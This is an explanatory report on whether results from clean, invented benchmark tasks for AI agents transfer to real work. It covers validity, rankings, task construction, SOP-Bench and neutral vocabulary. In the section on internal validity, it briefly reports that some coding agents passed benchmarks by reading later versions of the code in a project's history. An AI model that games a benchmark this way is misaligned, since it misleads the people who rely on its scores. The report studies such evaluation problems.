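# Synthetic and real-world task corpora for evaluating AI agents: do results from clean, neutral-vocabulary benchmarks transfer?

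## What does it mean for a benchmark result to transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. For example, it might look up an order in a shop's database, read the refund rules, issue the refund and write to the customer. Researchers and companies measure and compare how well agents do such tasks using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for marking the results. Some benchmarks draw their tasks from work that people needed done anyway, such as repairs to faulty software. In many others, a researcher, a program or another language model invented the tasks for the test. These invented tasks often use plain or even meaningless words, include no irrelevant documents and have one right answer.

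A benchmark result transfers if it also holds for the documents, tools and users of actual work. The result can be a score (the agent completed 80% of the tasks), a ranking (agent A beat agent B) or an effect (agents failed more often when the procedure got longer). Any one of these can transfer without the others, and some disagreements about benchmarks arise because people mean different kinds of result.

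### The parts of an agent benchmark

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents in conversations with a simulated customer, played by a second language model. Each task gives the simulated customer an instruction that specifies who they are, what they want and what they prefer. The agent never sees this instruction and has to learn the request by talking to the customer. It is given a policy document containing the company's rules, and it can read and change a database only through a set of tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and checks that the agent gave the customer the information they needed.

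Most agent benchmarks have five parts in some form: an instruction, documents, tools, a starting state and an answer check. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists much the same parts for τ-bench and two later benchmarks of its type. The rule or program that supplies the correct answer is called the oracle.

Benchmarks of this kind test the result of the agent's actions, regardless of what the agent claims. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Such a check can give the wrong result when an agent does something its author didn't foresee. Anthropic also describes how its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the policy and got the user a better solution than the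 one the check required.

An agent's model runs inside a layer of software, called the scaffold or harness, that passes it the documents, carries out its tool calls and determines when the run ends. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model can score differently in another scaffold.

The evaluator marks each task 1 for success or 0 for failure and averages the marks. With m tasks and marks X₁ to Xₘ, the score is (X₁ + … + Xₘ)/m, so an agent that completes 31 of 50 tasks scores 0.62. If the agent attempts each task several times, each mark becomes the share of attempts at that task that succeeded. Evaluators still have to choose whether to report this average, the chance that every attempt succeeds, or the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at every task, the chance that all of three attempts succeed, written pass^3,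 is 0.75³, or about 42%, as Anthropic calculates. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds, written pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. For a shop that wants every refund handled properly, pass^3 is the more relevant measure.

### From invented tasks to real ones

Benchmark tasks range from synthetic to real. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, sorts benchmarks into four types by how their tasks are constructed.

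Experts can design benchmark tasks, as they did for GAIA, whose questions require looking things up and reasoning about them, and LegalBench, which tests legal judgment. The designers control the difficulty and define exactly what counts as correct, but they may leave out conditions under which people actually delegate work.

Researchers can also turn real requests into benchmark tasks. SWE-bench takes problem reports and the code they refer to from the code-sharing site GitHub, and SpreadsheetBench takes workbook questions from user forums. The materials are real, but the range of tasks depends on which source the researchers chose and how they filtered it.

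A third approach is to build an interactive environment, such as a working website or a phone with apps, put it in a known state, give the agent a request and inspect the state afterwards. In AndroidWorld, a messaging task counts as complete only when the intended message appears in the phone's message database. This approach tends to exclude tasks whose results a program can't verify.

Tasks that researchers build from professional workspaces come closest to the work people actually delegate to agents. Experts in the relevant occupations wrote GDPval's tasks, TheAgentCompany simulates a firm's internal services, and Workspace-Bench gives the agent many files that depend on one another. These tasks take more work to build and mark.

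Xu and colleagues conclude that the four approaches "trade controllability for realism". That is roughly the right ordering, but benchmarks at the most realistic end still contain a good deal of invention (the firm in TheAgentCompany does not exist), and those at the expert-designed end contain real material (FinQA's questions are about real financial reports). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 32.3% used partly real tasks, 36.9% used representative tasks such as exam-style questions, and 40.7% used constructed tasks, including 28.5% that used only constructed tasks. The review stops at 2024 and includes many benchmarks that involve no agent, so these shares give only a rough idea of the agent benchmarks of 2026.

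It helps to stop asking whether a corpus (a collection of tasks with their documents, tools and checks) is real, and to ask about five properties separately:

- Origin: did anybody need the task done, or did it come into being for the test?
- Vocabulary: do the tools, fields and products have the names that a workplace gives them, or neutral ones such as "item 4" or a random string?
- Structure: do the steps, branches and dependencies follow those of some actual procedure?
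- Noise: how much irrelevant, missing or contradictory material does the agent meet, and do the tools ever fail?
- Answer check: who or what decides that the work is good enough, and by what standard?

A corpus can be real in some respects and synthetic in others. Bean and colleagues mention a benchmark that collected shopping tasks from real people and then had agents carry them out on a mock website. In BenchCAD, described in the survey by Xu and colleagues, a program generates the industrial parts, but their structure is largely realistic because the families of parts follow engineering standards. SWE-bench uses real problem reports and real code, and checks answers with an automated test suite. GDPval uses new tasks, and human experts judge the deliverables by comparing them blind with those of professionals.

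A clean invented corpus and a real one usually differ in all five properties, so if scores on the two differ, nobody can tell which property caused the difference.

### Internal, external and construct validity

Psychologists and social scientists met this problem long before there were language models, and the field has taken over their terms.

Internal validity is how confident we can be that a difference in results was caused by the factor the researcher varied. Suppose an agent completes a five-step refund procedure more often than a twenty-step one. If the longer version also relies on a tool that often times out, length may not be the cause. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also apply the term to whether a single high score means the agent is capable. They list cases where it did not, such as coding agents that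 found the fix by reading later versions of the code in the project's history. They also list cases where scores were too low, such as a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5 caused by overly strict scoring in the benchmark CORE-Bench.

External validity is how far a result holds for tasks, settings and users other than those tested. In SWE-bench, for example, the software's maintainers would not have accepted half of the solutions that passed the tests, so passing was a poor guide to whether a project would use the code.

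Construct validity is how far a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. CRMArena gives agents access to a company's customer records but grades only the final answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a correct answer does not show that the agent queried the records correctly. The check therefore does not support treating the score as a measure of skill in handling customer records.

Whether a test's design threatens its internal validity depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity test that cuts the agent off after a fixed amount of text. If the test is meant to show what the agent can do in general, the cut-off damages internal validity because it stops capable agents early. If the test is only meant to describe that agent with that allowance, the measurement is sound, but it may not hold for users who allow more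 text.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the oversight of robotic agents, claims internal validity because its scores distinguish between systems known to differ in design, but says its external validity has not been demonstrated. To test external validity, it proposes comparing the benchmark's rankings with incident rates and audit findings after deployment.

### Levels, rankings and effects

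Suppose four imaginary agents carry out short and long procedures, once in a clean invented corpus and once in a corpus of real work. These are their invented success rates, in per cent:

| Agent | Clean, 5 steps | Clean, 20 steps | Real, 5 steps | Real, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 74 | 58 | 53 |
| B | 85 | 66 | 49 | 45 |
| C | 77 | 57 | 41 | 35 |
| D | 70 | 49 | 30 | 26 |

The agents rank in the same order in every column, with A first and D last, but their scores do not transfer. A buyer who expected agent A to complete 92% of short procedures would see it complete 58%.

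The effect of length transfers partly, in direction but not in size. The fifteen extra steps lowered the agents' scores by about 20 points on average in the clean corpus and by about 5 in the real one. This could easily happen if many real tasks fail at the outset because a document is missing, since fewer tasks then remain that the extra steps could cause to fail. Whether an effect transfers also depends on the scale used to measure it. Falls from 80 to 60 and from 40 to 30 differ in points, but both are reductions of 25%.

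A rank correlation measures the agreement between two orders, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the agents' ranks in the two orders. Kendall's τ is the share of agent pairs that the two orders rank the same way minus the share that they rank oppositely. If the clean order is A, B, C, D and the real order is B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, while ρ = 0.8.

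Model rankings tend to transfer better than absolute scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedure. Accuracy dropped substantially on the new images, but the models that did better on the old test sets still did better on the new ones. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, endorses the lesson that researcher Moritz Hardt draws from this, but only for models trained on the same data and compared on related tasks. Agents from rival companies do not meet that condition.

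*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a subset of an agent benchmark's tasks can stand in for the whole. Across eight benchmarks, rankings from the best subsets had Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full rankings. The lowest Kendall correlation among these subsets was 0.80, which means that nine in ten pairs of agents were in the same order as on the full benchmark. Predictions of the scores themselves were far less consistent. They accounted for 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest condition, but only 65% when the agents used a scaffold that had not been used to fit the prediction. These results are encouraging, but the test is mild because each subset is part of the benchmark it predicts, which makes some agreement inevitable, and no tasks come from outside that benchmark.

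A competition for industrial-maintenance agents gives a harsher picture. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, compare its public leaderboard with a hidden evaluation. On the planning track, with 20 teams, the rank correlation was 0.69 and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower, so the order survived in part and the level did not. On the execution track the correlation was −0.13. Patel and colleagues argue from this and other evidence that rankings based on aggregate scores do not transfer to new settings. The competition supports something weaker. Only 13 teams entered into the execution figure, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, which is compatible with moderate agreement and with strong reversal. (They also cite the ImageNet replication as showing that ranks fall under a modest shift, which is the opposite of what the textbook reports.)

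Statisticians would add a smaller step before any of these, from the benchmark's own questions to similar ones. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed set but not on the wider population, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, and a clean invented task may not be similar to any task in an office.

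A more modest kind of finding, that something can happen, also transfers well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of scoring methods on τ²-bench, says that its percentages should not be expected to hold elsewhere, but that other researchers should be able to rely on its finding that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious type of failure. One sound example is enough to establish this kind of finding, though it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

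### What the dispute is about

Critics of artificial tasks doubt that results on them predict much about performance in real use. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, checked more than 1,300 benchmark papers against criteria for use in government and found no benchmark that met them all. They expect the collection of tasks to be realistic as a whole, as well as each task. Discretionary decisions take up a small part of a public servant's time, so a benchmark containing only such decisions would misrepresent the job even if every case were authentic. They describe a validity gap between benchmarks and deployment, but concede that its size is unknown.

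The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) goes further and argues that what matters in deployment is whether people learn, decide or work better with the system, which testing the system by itself does not measure.

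Controlled tasks are useful because they make an agent's failures easier to explain. In a realistic workspace, an agent may fail because the request was ambiguous, a file was missing, a tool broke, or it could not do the work. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to measure only the ability in question, since complicated instructions can disproportionately lower weaker models' scores, and the resulting gap can be mistaken for a difference in reasoning. A clean corpus removes most of these other explanations. If success falls when the only change is a longer procedure, the length is very probably the cause.

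Bean and colleagues only partly share this view. They also warn that exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so a model's score on them would not predict its performance with larger numbers.

Much of the critics' evidence concerns levels of performance, and on those they are probably right. The defenders mostly want to measure effects, which can be right even when the levels are wrong, as long as the causes don't interact. If lengthening a procedure lowers an agent's performance about as much in a cluttered workspace as in a clean one, the clean experiment measures the effect of length well enough. If clutter and length make each other's effects worse, or clutter does so much damage that length hardly matters, even a carefully run clean experiment gives the wrong size for the effect, and possibly the wrong priority for anyone trying to improve the agent. To find out which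 of these is true, researchers have to lengthen the real procedures too, because more care within the clean corpus cannot reveal it.

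## Why and how are clean, invented task sets built?

### The defence of artificial experiments

Critics often object that clean tasks don't resemble real office work. Experimental psychologists faced the same kind of complaint for decades. The psychologist Douglas Mook answered it in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, arguing that critics fault experiments for not generalizing to the real world when the experimenters often never meant them to.

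An experimenter may want to test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. In one of Mook's examples, Harry Harlow let infant monkeys choose between an artificial mother made of wire mesh and one made of terry cloth and warmed by a light bulb. No monkey meets either in the wild, and the experiment did not show how wild monkeys behave. But the infants preferred the cloth mother, so Harlow could reject the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve their hunger.

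For benchmarks, this defence covers claims that a well-run clean experiment can establish, such as "a model can lose track of a procedure even with every step in front of it" or "success falls when the procedure gets longer and nothing else changes". It also covers using such an experiment to refute a general claim, for example that any model good at exam mathematics can reliably carry out simple arithmetic instructions.

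Results from an invented task set are not enough to show that agents can complete 48% of industrial procedures, that agent A is the better one to buy, or that a company would gain 15 points by halving the length of its procedures. These claims about workplaces need evidence from workplaces. It is easy to run an experiment that supports a more modest claim and then word the conclusion as one of these.

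Mook also argued that artificiality sometimes makes a generalization stronger. If an agent can't complete a five-step refund when the instructions are complete and the tools all work, it is reasonable to infer that it will do worse in a cluttered office, as long as cleaning up the task only made it easier. But cleaning can also remove things that help, such as familiar tool names or a customer who can answer a question.

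### Nonsense syllables

The precedent for neutral vocabulary is the nonsense syllable, which the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in *Memory* (1885). He made about 2,300 syllables by putting a vowel sound between two consonants in every way he could, then drew them at random to form lists. He read each list aloud, at 150 beats a minute, until he could recite it without hesitation. He thought poetry and prose were unsuitable because a passage may be funny, beautiful or rough in its rhythm, and these influences vary irregularly. Syllables also gave him an endless supply of new lists of whatever length he wanted.

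Ebbinghaus knew that his material was not really neutral, and called it "still far from ideal". Some lists were much harder than others for no reason he could see. His learning times for the lists varied about as much as his times for passages of Byron's *Don Juan*. He suspected that his mother tongue made some combinations of letters easier to learn. Designers who replace the word "refund" with a random string may have the same problem, since a model will have seen some strings far more often than others.

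He also anticipated the complaint that his tests were artificial. He replied that physicists study freely falling bodies and frictionless machines, which don't exist in nature either, and combine what they learn from these simple cases to understand complicated ones. His tests, he wrote, could never have been meant to determine absolute values precisely. He wanted comparative results, such as how much more work a longer list takes.

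The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett attacked Ebbinghaus's method in 1932. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, summarizes the objection: nobody can fully remove meaning from material a person has to respond to, and trying to do so creates artificial conditions that reveal little about everyday life. People normally remember things with the help of past experience, in a social setting, and because something interests them, and Ebbinghaus had tried to remove all three influences. Kihlstrom, in *Memory Research*, quotes Bartlett's remark that the method enforced "a perfectly automatic attitude of repetition in the learner".

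Mook's defence does little to answer Bartlett's complaint, because Mook was addressing doubts about external validity and the complaint was about construct validity. Bartlett argued that the syllables made people do something other than remember. If so, the experiment doesn't test a theory of memory even inside the laboratory. The same doubt applies to an agent given a refund policy written in meaningless codes. It may be following a procedure or solving a logic puzzle, and only a comparison with the same policy in ordinary words can show whether that makes a difference.

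The argument resumed in 1978, when Ulric Neisser told a conference on practical aspects of memory that psychologists had kept a "thundering silence" on the questions people care about, such as why it is hard to remember appointments and easy to find one's way around a home town after thirty years away. *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, by Banaji and Crowder (1989), is the reply most relevant to benchmarks. It distinguishes how lifelike a study's methods are from how widely its conclusions hold, which Banaji and Crowder thought Neisser had conflated. Both are desirable, but where researchers have to choose, Banaji and Crowder prefer contrived methods with general conclusions to lifelike methods without them.

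Their example of a lifelike study examined how people remember traffic accidents they were involved in or saw. Only 13 of 500 real cases could be analysed. After the accident, the researcher measured people's stereotypes about drivers, which the accident itself might have changed. Too many things varied for the result to apply anywhere else.

Their best example of the contrived kind began with laboratory experiments by Alan Baddeley and colleagues, who found that people can recall fewer words in order when the words take longer to say. Two other researchers noticed that the Welsh names for digits take longer to say than the English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would do worse on the digit-repeating part of an IQ test, but not on other parts, and field studies confirmed this.

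This is a good case for the laboratory, but it took a second study, in schools, to show that the effect held there. Banaji and Crowder accept this, saying that researchers should not be smug about how general laboratory principles are and need to test the applications "assiduously". Designers of clean benchmarks therefore have a sound reason to build them, but must also check the results elsewhere.

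### Building a refund task

Designers of clean corpora usually have to make the same series of decisions, whatever the subject. As an example, the table compares two invented versions of a refund procedure, a clean one and the kind a company builds up over some years of use.

| | Clean version | Company version |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Refuse if more than 30 days have passed since delivery. | Section 2: we accept returns up to 30 days after delivery (45 for Plus members). Section 7: the 30-day returns window opens on the date of dispatch. |
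| Opened goods | If the customer has opened the item, refund 80% of the price. Otherwise refund 100%. | 20% restocking fee on opened goods unless DOA. |
| Approval | If the refund is above £200, ask for approval. Otherwise pay it. | TL sign-off over £200. |
| Exceptions | None. | Goodwill credit where appropriate. |

"DOA" (dead on arrival) means faulty when delivered, and "TL" means team leader. The company's staff know these abbreviations, but the document doesn't explain them.

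The designer first chooses the steps, the branches, and which steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Of the clean procedure's five routes, one ends in refusal, and the other four combine opened or unopened goods with payment or approval. Because the designer has laid out this structure in advance, they can add a check or a branch and measure how the success rate changes. The clean procedure leaves out the history that shaped the company's version, such as the extra fifteen days that somebody once promised to Plus members.

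A program then generates instances by filling in dates, prices and conditions. If it picks delivery dates evenly from the last 60 days, half the orders will fail the time check, and none of those tasks will test the calculation. The designer can avoid this by generating 20 orders for each of the five routes. That gives every route the same weight, whereas in a real shop nearly all requests might follow the same one. Generating instances also lets each test use new ones, whose answers a model can't have seen in training.

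Next, the designer has to put the procedure into words. With a template, the same rule always appears in the same sentence, so differences in wording can't explain differences in success. The designer can also use the template to swap in neutral terms, such as "record R" for the order and "value V" for the refund. This step removes abbreviations, cross-references and everything staff know without being told.

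The agent also needs tools and data. In a clean corpus, a tool that looks up an order always responds with the delivery date, the price and whether the customer opened the item. If the agent fails, the designer can be fairly sure it had access to every fact it needed. An agent working with real data might find the delivery date missing because the courier never recorded it, or a note from the warehouse in the "opened" field.

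The oracle then computes the answers. Suppose a customer wants to return headphones that cost £240. The shop dispatched them 33 days ago, the courier delivered them 28 days ago, the customer has opened the box, and they write that the headphones "never really worked". Under the clean procedure, 28 days is within the limit and 80% of £240 is £192, which is below £200, so the agent should pay £192 without asking for approval. An agent that compared the price, rather than the refund, with the £200 limit would wrongly ask for approval, so the case is a useful test.

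The company version allows at least three answers. Under Section 7, the return is three days late and the agent should refuse it. Under Section 2, it is on time and the refund is £192. If "never really worked" counts as dead on arrival, there is no fee, so the refund is the full £240, and the team leader has to approve it. A program can compute any of these answers, but only after somebody has decided how to read the policy, and the benchmark then tests whether the agent agrees with that person's reading.

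In the last step, designers filter out duplicates, tasks that turn out to be impossible, and tasks on which reviewers disagree about the answer. This makes the marking fairer, but it also leaves the finished corpus with no tasks that competent people would argue about. A riskier filter is to remove tasks that a strong model fails, on the assumption that they must be broken. Some of them will be, but removing the valid ones inflates that model's score.

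### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

The tasks in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) are about as clean as tasks can be. They have no documents, customers or tools, so strictly speaking they test whether a model, rather than an agent, can follow a procedure.

Each task gives two numbers, x and y, and a list of steps. The first two variables are S₁ = x and S₂ = y, and each step makes a new variable by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two earlier ones. In the paper's example, the steps are S₃ = S₁ + S₂, S₄ = S₃ − S₂, S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂, S₆ = S₅ × S₃ and S₇ = S₆ − S₄. With x = 6 and y = 3, the steps give 9, 6, 2, 18 and 12, and the correct answer is the last value, 12.

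The two factors that matter are the number of steps, which runs from 5 to 95 in tens, and the look-back, which is how far back a step can reach for its inputs. With a look-back of k, the step that computes Sₜ picks two different variables from the previous k. At a look-back of 3, for example, S₇ can use S₄, S₅ and S₆. (As the paper states the rule, a look-back of 1 would leave only one variable to pick from, so the easiest setting must have worked slightly differently.)

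Panda and colleagues generated 55 datasets of 1,000 tasks each, with 100 tasks at every length. At a look-back of 1, they used five kinds of input numbers and, with each, five kinds of procedure, one for each of the four operations and one that mixed them. At look-backs of 2 to 7, they used only the mixed procedures, to save money. They ran 15 publicly available models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, once on each task, and rounded each model's first answer to three decimal places before marking it.

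Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Accuracy dropped by a further 23.85 percentage points when steps could refer back up to seven steps instead of only to the immediately preceding variable. Models that first gave a wrong answer almost never gave the right one later.

These effects are large, and company policies or faulty tools cannot explain them. But a longer procedure can also mean harder arithmetic, because repeated multiplication produces enormous numbers. The answers to the multiplication tasks ranged over more than 190 orders of magnitude, and models scored about 35% higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues concluded that the size of the answers may contribute to some failures but does not fully explain the overall decline.

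Another part of the decline involves outputs with no usable answer. Models had to put their result between two tags, and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, it fell by 60.8 points. Many models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. A model that stops early and one that completes every step but gets a division wrong both score zero, although they would need different fixes.

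If a model had the same independent chance p of getting each step right, it would complete n steps with probability pⁿ. A success rate of 63% over 5 steps would imply p ≈ 0.91, which predicts a success rate close to zero over 95 steps (0.91⁹⁵). The actual rate was 20%, so the average curve can't describe one typical model that makes mistakes at a constant rate. It probably mixes models and operations that hold up well over many steps with others that fail from the start. Two of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, scored so low on the short procedures that their scores couldn't fall much further. The 43-point drop is therefore very likely the wrong size for the effect of length on a particular agent.

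Panda and colleagues say their results describe a relationship between complexity and performance but don't establish its precise cause. They also say the findings may not generalize beyond synthetic arithmetic, since the tasks include no branching, interpretation of meaning, tools or interaction. They did not test commercial frontier models. An agent that could run code might pass the whole procedure to an interpreter instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

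Within those limits, this is the kind of study Mook defended. It shows that models can fail to carry out a complete, unambiguous procedure they have been given, and that they fail more often as the procedure gets longer. The refund procedure has only a few steps and one multiplication, so the 63% and 20% figures are little help in predicting how often an agent would get it right.

### SOP-Bench: a synthetic corpus that tries to look real

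In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) at Amazon start from the opposite complaint, that existing benchmarks use clean, synthetic prompts that avoid the messiness of real procedures. Their benchmark tests agents on standard operating procedures (SOPs), the written instructions that companies give staff for recurring tasks. The first edition has 1,811 tasks in ten domains, including patient intake, aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods.

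The researchers also looked at real procedures, including one for registering patients at a Texas health centre. Staff must verify the patient's insurance in step 4 and again in step 6. The procedure doesn't explain how to do this or why it has to happen twice, though an experienced clerk would probably know.

The procedures in the first edition were synthetic, however. A person provided a one-line description of the business task and a short outline of what it involves. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, then produced the rest in stages:

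1. a schema, which lists the data fields and the values they can take
2. the written procedure
3. a dataset with the inputs and correct outcomes for each task
4. specifications for the tools
5. the code that makes the tools work.

Human experts checked the material along the way for errors, inconsistencies and ambiguous logic.

Nandi and colleagues explain that the schema comes first because, without it, the model wrote the instruction "Calculate the smoking risk index using preferred methodology". With the schema, the instruction specified the three possible values: never, former and current. The researchers treat the first version as a defect, which it is for a benchmark with a single correct answer. But real procedures contain similarly vague instructions, such as the Texas one to verify the insurance. The pipeline has to remove this vagueness before it can produce reliable answers.

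In a second stage, the model or a human author added noise back in by rewriting some procedures to include background information, loosely related best practices and outdated alternatives, and by adding redundant tools that resembled the useful ones. Most of this noise can distract the agent but doesn't change what it should do. The contradiction between Sections 2 and 7 of the refund policy is different because it leaves the correct answer in doubt.

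They tested two common agent designs. The function-calling agent, in which the model issues structured requests to tools, completed 27% of the tasks on average. The ReAct agent, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, completed 48%. Both score above 90% on ToolBench, an earlier test of tool use. When an agent had access to many more tools than the task needed, it called a wrong one nearly 100% of the time.

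The finding about surplus tools is a useful warning about what can happen, whatever the rate would be elsewhere. Nandi and colleagues also conclude that the success rates show a substantial gap between agents' abilities and the demands of real procedures. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because the rates depend on how many distractions the designers added and how they weighted the ten domains, and neither choice was based on a company's actual work. The rates also come from agents from 2025 or earlier.

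The complexity ratings are another reason for caution about generated material. Three human experts and Claude 3.5 rated each procedure from 1 to 10. The experts gave warehouse package inspection 4.67 and patient intake 4.33, while the model gave them 9 and 7. Across the ten procedures, the experts' ratings ranged from 4.33 to 9.67, but the model rated nothing below 7. A designer who used the model's ratings to separate easy tasks from hard ones would have divided them rather differently from one who used the experts' ratings.

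In a later edition of SOP-Bench, human experts wrote the procedures, and AI models generated the tools and data. It has more than 2,000 tasks in 12 domains. Of the five properties from the previous section, vocabulary and structure are closer to real work than in the earlier edition, but the agent still acts on invented records through invented tools. Writing procedures is a sensible use of experts' time, since a page of instructions from someone who knows the job can support hundreds of generated cases. However, differences in results between the two editions can't be attributed to the change in authorship alone, because the domains and the number of tasks also changed.

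### When one source writes both the tasks and the answers

In clean corpora, the same program or language model often produces both the tasks and the correct answers. This generator-oracle coupling builds the same assumptions into both, so nothing in the corpus can contradict them, however many tasks are added.

Suppose the refund template says that customers can return goods "within 30 days", but the program that computes the answers treats day 30 as too late. An agent that accepts a return on day 30 has read the rule as most people would, but the benchmark marks it wrong and the designer blames the agent. If longer procedures contain more such limits, this error becomes more likely, and the agent's success will fall with length partly because of a bug in the answers. The coupling between template and program would then damage internal validity, which is supposed to be the main advantage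 of a clean corpus.

In the arithmetic study, Panda and colleagues say they deliberately kept awkward cases, such as division by zero, to see whether models would report them correctly. They compute the reference answers with a program that reads the same text as the model, a good precaution that keeps the answers consistent with the instructions. But the program they print skips any step that causes an error and continues with the next.

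If x = 4 and y = 4, and the steps are S₃ = S₁ − S₂, S₄ = S₁ ÷ S₃ and S₅ = S₄ + S₃, then S₃ is 0, so S₄ and S₅ are undefined. With ordinary Python numbers, the program skips S₄, then skips S₅ because S₄ doesn't exist, and the last value on its list is 0. If that value serves as the reference answer, a model that correctly replies "undefined" fails, and one that replies 0 passes. This shows that a faulty rule can go unnoticed in an oracle, but it is unlikely to account for much of the drop from 63% to 20%, because it can only affect the 40 of the 55 datasets that include division, and only tasks in which a denominator is exactly zero.

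In the first edition of SOP-Bench, a language model, Claude, generated the schema, procedure, data and tools. An error about how a hospital verifies insurance could therefore spread from the schema to the procedure, data and tools without making them inconsistent. The human experts were the only independent check. In the later edition, an expert writes the procedure, so a mistake in the generated data can at least conflict with the procedure.

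Designers can reduce the dependence between the generator and the oracle in a few ways. Someone who has not seen the generator can write a second oracle from the instructions alone, and the designer can then examine every task on which the two oracles disagree. People can work through a sample by hand, with extra cases at the limits, such as day 30 or a refund of exactly £200. Designers should also recheck tasks on which several strong agents give the same answer and the oracle marks it wrong.

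None of this helps when everyone makes the same assumption. If the instructions just say "days", two programmers may both count calendar days, and they won't find out that the shop's staff have always counted working days unless someone asks the shop.

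## Does replacing meaningful words with neutral ones change the result?

Researchers have tested Bartlett's doubt about meaningless material by giving language models similar tasks in ordinary and in neutral words. Most of these tasks are logic problems or planning puzzles, where the model has to find a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The models usually work without tools, so the results are better evidence about the model inside an agent than about the agent as a whole. Scores usually fall when neutral words replace meaningful ones, by a few per cent to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the kind of neutral word.

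### Four kinds of neutral vocabulary

Researchers use "obfuscation" to mean replacing the names in a task with uninformative ones while leaving its structure unchanged. The table shows one rule from the refund procedure in ordinary words and in four neutral versions.

| Vocabulary | The rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words | If the customer has opened the item, refund 80% of the price. |
| Random strings | If the xq7v has bw2k the r9tz, mf4j 80% of the h3pd. |
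| Invented pronounceable words | If the brelt has dorped the plome, sarn 80% of the trenk. |
| Abstract labels | If person P has done action 1 to item A, do action 2 with 80% of value V. |
| Plain general words | If the person has used the thing, give back 80% of the amount. |

Random strings carry the least meaning, but they are awkward to read and easy to miscopy. Invented words are easier to handle because they look like real words. Abstract labels, such as the S₁, S₂ and S₃ that Panda and colleagues use in their arithmetic procedures, still indicate what sort of thing each name refers to. Plain general words are the easiest to read but the least neutral, since "give back" still indicates which way the money goes.

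Some well-known "obfuscated" tasks replace meaningful words with unrelated real words rather than neutral ones, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a dataset that mixes the two approaches, replacing some names with non-specific words and others with deceptive ones. Deceptive words add false information as well as removing the original meaning, so a model that fails on such a task may still succeed when the names are neutral, such as "item A".

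### How wording changes a score

A meaningful name can help an agent by supplying information that the instructions leave out. The word "refund" implies that the money goes to the customer and that the agent shouldn't pay it twice. With a neutral name such as "action 2", the agent has only the stated rules to work from. Those rules are complete in a clean corpus, so the agent can still reach the right answer, but it has one less way to detect its own mistakes.

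Names can also mislead. Suppose a shop counts an item as "opened" only if the customer has broken the inner seal. An agent that relies on the usual meaning of the word will deduct 20% from the refunds of some customers who should get the full amount. The agent might do better with a neutral label and a definition.

Some names cue a model to recall a problem from its training data. The usual wording of a famous puzzle may also cue the solution, which leaves the model less to work out.

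Finally, unfamiliar wording can make a model write more. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It wrote an average of 3,633 tokens (short pieces of text) on ordinary versions of a block-stacking puzzle, and 16,186 when the researchers replaced the names in the same puzzles with unrelated ones. If a benchmark limits output length, a model may fail the neutral version because it reaches that limit before it answers.

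Neutral wording can therefore lower a score by removing help or adding work, or raise it by removing something misleading. The overall change in score doesn't show which of these happened.

### Logic problems and Mystery Blocksworld

Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical reasoning a content effect. The classic example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People have to say which cards they would turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. Far more of them get it right when the cards represent people and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They choose to check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

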